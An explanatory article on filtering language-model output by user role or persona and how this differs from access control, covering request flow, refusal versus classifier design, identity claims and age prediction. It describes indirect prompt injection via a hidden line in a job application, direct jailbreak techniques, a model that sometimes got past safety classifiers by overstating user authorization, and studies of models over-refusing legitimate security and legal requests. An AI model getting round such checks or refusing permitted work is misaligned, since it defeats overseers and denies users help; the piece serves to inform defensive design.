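# Guardrails that filter language-model output by user role and persona, and their limits as access control

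## The parts of a language-model application and where filters sit

Many organisations give their staff an assistant built on a large language model, and some want it to answer the same question differently depending on who asks. For example, a payroll clerk may need salary figures that a sales representative should not see. One way to do this is with a guardrail, or filter, which is a check outside the main model that inspects a request or an answer and can allow it, block it, remove parts of it or rewrite it. A context-dependent filter has rules that change with the user, the task or the setting.

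Access control, which computer security used long before language models, determines who may open a file. A filter works on text going into or out of the model. Anyone building an assistant must decide when it can rely on a filter to keep one user from seeing what another may see. That depends largely on which data has already reached the model when the filter runs, and the easiest way to find out is to follow a single request.

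### One request through a workplace assistant

Suppose a sales representative asks a language-model application what bonus the regional managers get this year. The personnel department keeps the figures in a spreadsheet.

The representative logs in before typing anything. The sign-in service receives a user name, a password and usually a second proof, such as a code from a phone, and issues a token, a small record that identifies the user to other programs. The language model is not involved in signing in. Per-user policies depend on the application passing the token on with the request. According to Microsoft, the data security policies in Purview, its data-governance product, need such a token to apply to an interaction. If an application calls the model under one company-wide key instead, the request does not identify the user, so a per-user policy cannot be applied.

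The application then assembles the model's input, which begins with the system prompt. This prompt contains the developer's instructions, such as "You are a helpful financial assistant", an example from the US standards institute NIST (2025). A developer can add a line with the user's role. The application and the model both process the system prompt, but the user ordinarily doesn't see it. NIST also describes attacks that get a model to reveal the prompt, so it is a poor place for secrets.

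The model was not trained on this year's bonuses, so the application searches the company's files and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. This step is called retrieval, and it may or may not apply the sales representative's permissions. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Teams and Outlook, searches only the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open. If the representative has no permission to open the bonus spreadsheet, none of it enters the input, and the later stages do not have to filter it out. But an application can also search under its own account, with access to every file. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents, meaning language models that act through other software, often hold broad credentials like these. The bonus figures can then enter the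 model's input, and every later stage has to keep them out of the output.

An input filter reads the user's message, though its place in the order of steps varies. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes two checks in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for building filters. One checks the message before the application calls the model, and the other checks the retrieved passages. The message filter receives only the question. The question about bonuses is routine from the head of personnel but not allowed from the sales representative, and because the wording is the same, the filter can separate the two only if the application also gives it the user's role. Many products do not check for permission at all. The risks that Microsoft lists for the filters in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, include hate, violence, prompt attacks and personal data, but not a user's lack of permission.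 Jing and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a filter that also sorts text by harmful content, on 80 unauthorized actions, and it let 72 through.

The model comes next, and it receives the system prompt, retrieved passages and question as one run of text. NIST traces many of these applications' security weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The model processes a heading that reads "personnel department only" as more text. It may still decline to answer because of its training or system prompt, but that refusal comes from the model rather than a filter.

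Instead of an answer, the model may output a tool call, such as a query to the payroll database. The application runs the query under some account's permissions and adds the result to the model's input, so new data can arrive after the input filter has finished. Foundry offers separate checks on the tool call and on the content it returns, but both are still in preview and the developer has to configure them. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a control for violent content on the user's message and the final answer but none on its tools, so nothing scans the tool calls or their results. Tool checks set on the underlying model wouldn't apply either, because the agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's.

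The output filter receives the draft answer, along with the question and the user's role if the developer passes them on. It is the last point where software can remove confidential data, such as a bonus figure. Microsoft says that in Copilot this stage includes further calls to the company's data and checks for security, compliance and privacy. NVIDIA describes input and output filters as the most common kinds, which suggests that many applications don't filter the steps in between.

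Finally, the representative reads the reply. Copilot keeps a copy in the user's chat history, and the program that coordinates the exchange logs it for auditing, as Microsoft explains for the chat version. If the output filter missed a figure, that figure is now also in the chat history and the audit log.

### Permissions, roles and personas

Authentication establishes who the user is, and authorization determines what that user may see or do. The sales representative passes authentication but should be denied authorization. Access control is the mechanism that enforces the decision on every attempt to reach a resource. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a NIST handbook (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), treats "access control" and "authorization" as synonyms, but it too describes a separate mechanism that receives the request, decides and enforces,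 often with one component for deciding and another for enforcing.

The simplest record of permissions is an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups who may open a given resource. Some versions of NIST's definition also include what each may do with it. Every file needs its own list, and someone has to keep it up to date. Hu and colleagues point out that when owners fail to remove people from a list, users accumulate privileges over time.

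Role-based access control cuts down that work. A role is a position that the organisation records, such as payroll clerk, and the permissions attach to the role. If the company gives payroll clerks the right to read the salary file, a new clerk can read it from the day of appointment, and a clerk who moves to sales loses the right along with the role. Roles can also form a hierarchy. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, write the set of requests open to a role r as

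A(r) = ⋃ S(r′), taken over all roles r′ ≤ r,

where S(r′) is the set of requests that belong to role r′, and r′ ≤ r means that r inherits the permissions of r′. A chief executive at the top of the tree can therefore make any request that a subordinate can.

Attribute-based access control computes permission when a request is made, using facts about the user, the resource and the situation. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one rule lets all nurse practitioners in a hospital's cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. When a new nurse joins, the hospital records the nurse's job and department, and the rule applies without anyone having to edit it. A stricter rule could also require recent training in data protection, or a particular location. Roles are poorly suited to such combinations because each combination needs its own role, so administrators end up with many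 roles that have few members each.

A persona is a broader description of the user. In the handbook, it still comes from records. A woman who works as a gate guard for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at the weekend has two personas, and her authority as a guard does not apply in her second job. In language-model applications, the word also covers age group, expertise and purpose, and the description may come from a record, the user's own claim or a guess based on the conversation. Someone who types "I am a doctor" has a persona, but the application would need to check the hospital's records to establish whether that person also has the role of doctor.

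### False permits and false denials

A system that separates users can make two kinds of error. A false permit is a request that the system answered but should have denied, and the false permit rate is the share of unauthorized requests that are answered. A false denial is a request that the system denied but should have answered, and the false denial rate is the share of authorized requests that are denied. These names avoid the ambiguity of "false positive" and "false negative". Almheiri and colleagues use "false positive" for access wrongly granted, while Microsoft's guidance on Foundry uses it for legitimate content wrongly blocked.

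Here are invented counts for a filter that handles 1,000 requests:

| | Answered | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| 900 authorized requests | 880 | 20 (false denials) |
| 100 unauthorized requests | 80 (false permits) | 20 |

The filter gets 900 of the 1,000 decisions right, an accuracy of 90%, but it answers 80% of the unauthorized requests. A much stricter filter that denied all 100 unauthorized requests and 100 of the authorized ones would also be 90% accurate, as would a filter that answered everything. When most requests are legitimate, as is likely in an ordinary office, accuracy mainly measures how the system handles authorized requests.

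Almheiri and colleagues trained classifiers to grant or deny requests by role. On one type of data, one of these classifiers reached 90.0% accuracy, with a false denial rate of 4.7% and a false permit rate of 18.9%. Jing and colleagues tested three models as permission checkers on 1,215 requests, of which 767 were authorized and 448 were not. The requests came from public examples for two authorization engines, which are programs that compute permissions from formal rules, and the engines supplied the correct answers.

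| Checker | Accuracy | False permits (of 448) | False denials (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | 12 | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | at most 111 |

Safeguard, OpenAI's model for checking text against written policies, mostly errs by refusing people who have permission. The smaller Qwen model answers more than half of the requests it should deny. An organisation choosing between them would learn little about this difference from their scores of 84% and 69%. The larger Qwen model does very well, but it was tested on formal policies and given the full text and the facts it needed. A filter that has to judge a paragraph of prose about bonuses has a less clearly defined task.

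Even a count of blocked requests can be misleading. In a second test, Jing and colleagues kept an action fixed, such as a refund, and changed only the evidence of permission, so that a checker could not succeed by always approving or always rejecting. They ran Qwen3.5-9B with two output formats. Neither format let a forbidden action through, but the first completed 71 of the 80 authorized actions and the second only 10. With the second format, the model usually returned text that the surrounding software could not interpret, so the software blocked the action by default. This fault accounted for 58 of the 80 forbidden actions blocked with that format, and the model correctly denied only the other 22.

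Whether it is worse to wrongly disclose information or wrongly withhold it depends on the data. A disclosure can't be undone once a sales representative has seen the figure, while a clerk whom the system wrongly denies can usually ask a colleague. But false denials can also weaken security, because Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch off the guardrail or grant broader permissions.

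### Honest users, determined users and outside text

A filter's error rate also depends on who sends the requests. Most employees are honest, if sometimes curious. A representative who wonders about the managers' bonuses asks in plain words, perhaps unaware that the figures are confidential, and drops the matter when the assistant declines. For users like this, testing the filter on ordinary questions gives a fair estimate of how often it will fail.

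When a system's primary user tries to get past its rules, NIST calls this a direct prompting attack. The techniques it lists include telling the model not to refuse, drawing it into role-play, and encoding the request so that it looks unlike anything in the model's safety training. The user can also keep trying. If a filter wrongly allows 2% of unauthorized requests and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns from each denial may need far fewer.

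Outside text can mislead the model even when the user has done nothing wrong. For example, a personnel manager might ask the assistant to read a job application and reply to the applicant, when the application contains a hidden line instructing the model to include the salary table. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls a document that the assistant reads and doesn't need an account. The manager's login is genuine and the manager is allowed to see the salary table, so a filter that checks the reply against the manager's role won't block it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, suggests treating such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can steer into using its powers for the outsider's benefit. Developers can train models to give instructions priority over data, or mark for the model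 which text is data. In the centre's view, these measures try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one.

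## How a filter differs from a model's own refusal

When the sales representative asks about the managers' bonuses and the assistant replies that it can't share them, the representative can't tell whether the model wrote that reply or a filter discarded the model's answer and showed a stock message. Whoever runs the assistant needs to know which happened, because refusals and filters fail in different ways and different people can fix each.

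A language model writes a refusal the same way it writes any other answer. It computes probabilities for the next piece of text given everything in its input, picks a piece, and repeats. Training determines when those probabilities favour declining. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it further on how an assistant should behave, a stage called post-training. In one common method, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the raters prefer a reply that declines to give a bomb recipe, the model becomes more likely to decline that request and similar ones.

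The system prompt shifts the probabilities again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the AI company's chat site, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. The instructions added to the text the model was given but didn't change its weights, the numbers set during training.

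A developer can also put role rules in the system prompt, such as "The user is a sales representative. Do not disclose pay." The model still has to enforce such a rule itself, although the mention of a role makes it easy to mistake for access control. If the representative types that the head of personnel has approved the request, the model has two conflicting pieces of text and no way to check either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models.

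### The filter's separate decision

Let s be the system prompt, d the retrieved passages and x the request. The model draws its answer y from a probability distribution:

y ~ p(y | s, d, x)

A refusal is one of the possible values of y. A filter computes something else:

g(x, y, r) ∈ {allow, block, redact, rewrite}

Here r is the user's role, which the application can take from the sign-in record rather than the conversation. The application shows the answer y unchanged only if the filter g returns "allow". An input filter runs before the model answers, so it has only the user's input x and the role r.

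The advantage of a separate filter g is that a representative who gets the model to write out the bonuses still has to get that text past the filter.

The filter g may be inexact or unpredictable, depending on how it is built. At its simplest, g is a few lines of code that block any answer containing a number from the bonus column. Such code is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same result for the same input, and an administrator can read it to see why it blocked something. However, it would miss a paraphrase such as "a little over nine thousand". g can also be a language model that reads a policy written in prose, like OpenAI's Safeguard, one of the permission checkers that Jing and colleagues tested. Such a model can recognise a paraphrase, but clever wording can mislead it. Configuring it to repeat its verdict on identical text doesn't solve this, because a user can change the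 text.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards.

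"Safeguards" could mean trained refusals, filters or both. Anthropic's pages on earlier versions are more specific, and version 5.2 probably keeps the design they describe. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described the model's classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user is told.

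The cybersecurity filter in Fable 5.1 has two stages. A probe first screens all traffic. It is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. In its simplest form, a probe computes

σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If the probe flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model examines it, and the two verdicts together decide whether to block. So this "external" filter relies on a language model for one stage and on the inner workings of the model it guards for the other.

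Fable and Mythos differ only in their filters, and both keep the model's trained refusals. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters but still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. For tests that need a model without trained refusals, Anthropic uses a separate "helpful-only" version from the training process.

Switching to a weaker model when a classifier fires makes a large difference. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for the Firefox browser. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all the cybersecurity tests, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 responded instead, so Anthropic considers Fable's performance on such tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

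The filters can also be lifted separately. In June Anthropic announced a scheme that would give vetted biologists access to Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. In the notation above, r is the scheme the customer belongs to, and g returns different verdicts on the same virology question for members and non-members.

### Who can see, change and trace the decision

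The model processes the whole input but has no access to the sign-in system. A filter may receive less of the conversation, but the developer can pass it a verified role and the finished answer.

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain the model's refusals. It depends on the vendor for them, and they can change from one version to the next without the customer asking. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. But the customer can edit its own system prompt or filter settings within minutes.

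Vendors can also quickly change rules that sit outside the model's weights. Fable 5 launched with a measure that, without telling the user, made it less useful for developing frontier AI models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced the measure within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Learned filters take longer to change. Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses in detail, consulted experts, used the rules to produce new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. This took several weeks and cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The edited rules had no effect until the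 classifier was retrained, so anyone auditing such a filter has to test its behaviour as well as read its policy.

Filters and refusals also leave different records. A refusal leaves only a passage in the transcript, which an administrator has to find and recognise as a refusal. A filter can log each verdict with the time, the rule and the user's role. Because each activation is a separate event, Anthropic could report that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives and attacks that span many requests.

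When a model wrongly refuses, the user can rephrase or argue. Arguing with a filter is less likely to work, but the operator can look up the rule that fired and adjust it. Fable's users still get an answer from the weaker model, but performance drops measurably. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards firing on unrelated tasks.

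Changing a filter to catch more attacks can also make it flag more harmless requests. In summer 2026, a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls on the model. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

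If a model answers a request it should have refused (a false permit), an output filter can still catch the response. Handing a blocked request to another model carries a risk, though, because that model may lack adequate safeguards. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

### Data in a store and knowledge in the weights

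The bonus figures are in a spreadsheet, so a program can check the representative's permissions before sending any figures to the model. If the model never receives the figures, no prompt can make it reveal them.

Training spreads a model's knowledge of how to write an exploit across its weights, and every user's request runs through the same weights. An access control list needs a resource to attach to, such as a file or a database row, and a moment when someone asks to open it. Knowledge inside a model provides neither. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or try to remove the knowledge through further training. Access control can still determine who may use the model at all, as it does for Mythos, but it can't give different customers access to different parts of the model's knowledge.

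A company can lose access control over its own data by fine-tuning its assistant (training the model further) on that data. For example, it might use personnel files so that the assistant can answer questions about the firm. The model may memorise bonus figures from those files. If it does, every employee who uses the assistant is querying a model that contains them. Correcting the permissions on the original files won't remove the figures from the model. The company would have to rely on refusals and filters, restrict the assistant to people who may see the files, or go back to a version that wasn't trained on them.

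Once a passage has been retrieved, only a refusal or a filter can keep it out of the answer, as with knowledge in the model's weights. But a new conversation starts without the passage, and the application can check permissions again before retrieving it.

### Removing knowledge by training: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filters are of little use to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model without them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. A model's own refusals are built into the weights, but they may be weak. NIST reports that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 hacking tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. The news site TechInformed points out that the testers compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards had been disabled for the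 test. Those safeguards are on in the public versions, where the vendor decides whether they run.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot turned to training. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

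| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts could limit only what the additional training taught. That training added 47.7 points with the cuts and would have added 57.2 without them, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the gain. One likely reason they didn't prevent more is that writing exploits draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. A bonus figure is easier to leave out of a model, because the model can't work it out from general skill.

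Removal also affects every user equally, so a hospital's security team gets the same reduced model as an attacker. Moonshot would have to supply a second set of weights to give the team the stronger version, whereas Anthropic can change a filter.

### Refusals and filters together

Using a filter along with the model's own refusal gives a system two chances to stop a disclosure. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of unauthorized requests, and a filter alone would miss 10% of the same requests. If the errors are independent, 1% of the requests get through both. But if the filter misses half of the requests that the model wrongly answers, 5% get through, even though each component's own error rate is still 10%.

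Combining a filter with a model's own refusals can increase false denials. If each wrongly blocks 5% of authorized requests and the errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. If both wrongly block exactly the same requests, the total stays at 5%. Overlapping errors therefore block fewer authorized requests than independent errors would, but they also let more unauthorized requests through.

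A filter will probably miss some of the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. A request disguised as role-play or written in code can fool both the model and a filter that reads the same text. A vendor may also train both on similar examples, leaving the same gaps. A probe has a further weakness because it reads the main model's activations. If a disguise leads the model to process a harmful request much as it would a harmless one, those activations may mislead the probe too. Anthropic's second-stage classifier examines only what the screening passes on, so it may never examine a request that the probe missed. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

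The model can also work around the filter. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model getting past safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and similar incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

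Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the filter information that the conversation can't alter. Code that compares each answer with the bonus column will catch an exact figure however the user phrased the request. A role taken from the sign-in record stays the same whatever the user types. But if the system prompt and the filter both take the role from a record that still lists a former payroll clerk in that job, the model and the filter will both let the figures through.

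## How the system learns who the user is

A filter that treats a payroll clerk and a sales representative differently needs the user's role as input. That information can be attested, claimed or inferred. A login token or staff directory entry attests a role, because someone other than the user vouches for it. A user who types "I am a nurse" claims one. Software can also infer a persona, such as "probably under 18", from how someone writes or when they log in. The filter may receive only a short label like "role: nurse", which doesn't show where the information came from, so the developer has to keep track of the source.

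### A role from the directory

When the sales representative logs in, the sign-in service looks up the account in the staff directory and creates a token containing a user identifier, an expiry time and often a list of groups or roles. The service signs the token cryptographically so that any program that receives it can detect a change. The application verifies the signature, reads the role and sends it to the filter with each message. To pass as a payroll clerk, the representative would have to steal a clerk's login or token, or get an administrator to change the directory.

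The token only records the role the user had when it was issued, though. If a payroll clerk moves to sales at ten o'clock with 50 minutes left on the token, a filter that reads the role from the token will treat the clerk as payroll staff until 10:50. Looking up the role for each request avoids this delay, but only if someone has updated the directory. Either way, the user gets everything the old role allows, and the request looks authorized in the log.

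The role can also be lost when one program calls another. The web page may have the user's token while the service behind it calls the model with a shared key. A chat integration may forward a display name instead of an identifier, and a task that runs overnight may have no user attached.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code that builds the model's prompt in four open-source agent runtimes, the programs that connect a model to chat channels and tools. It examined one April 2026 version of each, and none passed the model a stable user identifier or a list of what the user may do.

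| Runtime | What the model receives | What the runtime itself checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Message text | Whether the sender is the owner, for owner-only tools |
| NemoClaw | Message text | Whether the chat is on an allowed list |
| SecLawAI | Message text, chat ID and first name | No check found |
| IronClaw | Message text | Which tenant and owner the data belongs to |

IronClaw comes closest to keeping the user's identity. Each message arrives with a stable user identifier, but the component that converts messages into the model's format omits it, copying only the text and a few other fields. Siu and colleagues think a small change to that component would fix the problem. SecLawAI does pass on a name, but the name is unverified because it comes from the messaging app Telegram, where users can change it whenever they like.

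OpenClaw's omission is deliberate. Its security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and its maintainers closed a report of the behaviour as "not planned". That seems reasonable for one person on one laptop, but it becomes a problem when a team connects the assistant to a shared channel.

The four runtimes are related (NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox), so the audit doesn't show how common the fault is in commercial products. It also concerns what reaches the model, whereas a filter could get the user's identity directly from the runtime. IronClaw already has an identifier that a filter could use, but a developer would have to add one to the other three. The audit found no check that compared a tool call with the user's own permissions, so apart from applying a few coarse rules, the runtimes left the decision to the model. Models given the missing information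 did better in the same project's tests, but still made many mistakes.

### "I am a nurse"

Anyone can type a claim about who they are, and the application can't check it, so such a claim shouldn't unlock confidential data. Models still react to these claims, sometimes with the opposite effect from what the user wants.

In an early demonstration, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. Most conversations began with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a request that the model refused some of the time. When the request was for a conservative political argument, GPT-3.5 refused liberal users 76% of the time and conservative users 44%. For liberal arguments, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. Even support for an American football team made a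 difference. The model treated fans more like conservatives if the team's supporters leaned Republican, and it refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than most.

GPT-3.5 also withheld dangerous or illegal information from women more often than from men. This result is less certain than the political one because Li and colleagues used only five biographies per group, all written by GPT-3.5. They found that two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on these requests, so the wording of the biographies may explain some of the gap between men and women.

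The user's identity should sometimes change the answer. A question about what dose of a sleeping pill is dangerous may be idle curiosity from most people but a warning sign from someone with depression. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark built from such cases. It has 157 user profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but risky from the user described. For comparison, another 429 requests are paired with harmless profiles, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. A good model would refuse most of the risky requests and few of the comparison requests.

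| Model | Refused when the profile made the request risky | Refused when the profile was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a filter model) | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The two sets differ in size and don't match request for request, but the nearly equal averages suggest that most of these models made little use of the profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did use it, but it also refused almost a third of the harmless cases. All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. A newer model would still need an accurate profile, and a user with an arson conviction can leave that out.

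Professionals who state their authority can be refused more often because of it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models, again from 2024, refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, for instance "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the rest. Most of this gap came from the mention itself, rather than from students mentioning authorization mainly when their requests sounded dangerous. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote those prompts to leave out the authorization, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which accounts for about 8 of the 10 points. They suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers.

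Some newer models behave the same way. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four models small enough to run on a law firm's own computers, using harmless requests on subjects such as violence and crime. Three of them, Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, refused significantly more often when the prompt opened with "I'm a defense lawyer" or a claim to work for a national supreme court. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after these introductions than after an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen 3, almost never refused.

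Llama and Apertus also refused more often after such an introduction when they worked on real court documents. When asked to extract key information from English paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the time without an introduction and 69.0% with the supreme-court one. Gemma almost never refused, with or without the introduction, so a firm has to test its own model with the introductions its lawyers use to find out whether it has the problem.

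Claiming expertise doesn't always cause refusals, but it may not bring any privileges either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models harmless questions about medicine and household safety, either anonymously or as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Users who claimed expertise didn't get fewer safety warnings, contrary to the team's preregistered prediction. In the medical questions, stating any identity, even that of a patient, made the answers about 45% longer.

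Claims can have more influence once an assistant remembers them. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) studied assistants that keep a record of the user's past conversations. When the assistant had no memory of the user, harmful requests phrased to suit that user succeeded no more often than ordinary harmful requests. With the memory in place, they succeeded far more often, though the size of the effect varied between users. Perhaps a sudden "I am authorized" resembles an attack while a background built up over weeks doesn't. Remembered claims can also become outdated. A user who mentions a nursing job in spring may have left it by autumn without telling the chatbot.

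A developer can still act on claims that make the rules stricter. Believing a user who writes "I'm 14" carries little risk, because an adult who wanted adult content would have no reason to say that. A claim that would relax the rules needs evidence beyond the user's word.

### Predicting age

Children who want fewer restrictions can enter a false date of birth, so ChatGPT doesn't rely on the stated age alone. Its age-prediction system, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the system uses the stated age along with the account's age, usual hours of activity and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation.

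If the system predicts that a user is a minor, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This version avoids romantic language, restricts violent or sexual roleplay and reduces content such as extreme dieting advice. The user keeps the account and can continue chatting.

When a system infers age, a teenager can't change the result by typing a different birthday, but might change it by chatting at adult hours about adult topics. The system can also mislabel an honest adult who has done nothing unusual. Because it updates its predictions, it may switch an account to the teen version after months on the adult one.

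The system's error rate is only partly public. In March 2026 The Decoder cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. At that rate, some 12 million of the roughly 100 million underage weekly users would get the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. The 12% also excludes adults mistaken for minors, and a developer can always reduce it by letting the system make more of those errors.

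Estimating age from speech can also fail. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, gave recordings of children under 13 to three models that accept audio. The models judged the speaker to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. In one case, a software library silently encoded the recordings twice, a fault that testing the model alone would have missed. The model then judged children of five to ten to be in their thirties and forties and invented explanations for these estimates.

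### Why half the flagged users can be adults

Even an accurate age predictor can wrongly flag many adults, because adults far outnumber minors. In a hypothetical service with 10,000 users, 500 of them minors, a predictor that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 450 minors and 475 adults.

| | Flagged as minor | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 minors | 450 | 50 |
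| 9,500 adults | 475 | 9,025 |

Of the 925 flagged users, 475 are adults, which is slightly more than half. In general, if a share π of users are minors, the predictor catches a share c of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the adults, then the probability that a flagged user is a minor is

P(minor | flagged) = cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)).

With c = 0.9, f = 0.05 and π = 0.05, 48.6% of the users the predictor flags as minors are minors. If half of all users were minors, the same predictor would be correct for 94.7% of those it flagged.

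*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects minors from conversation alone. The system must support its verdict with quotations and distinguish a pupil from a parent who is talking about a child's homework. On a test set of synthetic conversations, half of them representing minors, it caught 90% of the minors, and 94% of the users it flagged were minors. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. At the same error rates, only about 43% of the people it flagged in the invented service, where 5% of users are minors, would be minors. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the output alone to trigger high-stakes automatic actions.

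Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more minors but also wrongly flag more adults. If the service then caught 95% of minors and wrongly flagged 10% of adults, it would find 25 more minors and restrict 475 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to each group. The missed minors get content meant for adults, while the flagged adults lose some features until they appeal.

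### Appealing against a prediction

An adult in ChatGPT for Teens can appeal through Persona, an outside company unrelated to the term "persona" used here. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and sends it only a date of birth or an age prediction. The selfie therefore seems to replace an age estimate based on behaviour with one based on the user's face, while the ID provides an attested date of birth. After either check, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

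The January announcement promised adults wrongly placed in the teen version a "fast, simple" way back to the adult one. The process does correct the label, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resent having to hand over more personal information because ChatGPT misclassified them. In the invented service, 475 adults would have to choose between providing that information and staying in the teen version. Some would probably stay, and a company that counts only successful appeals would leave them out of its error count.

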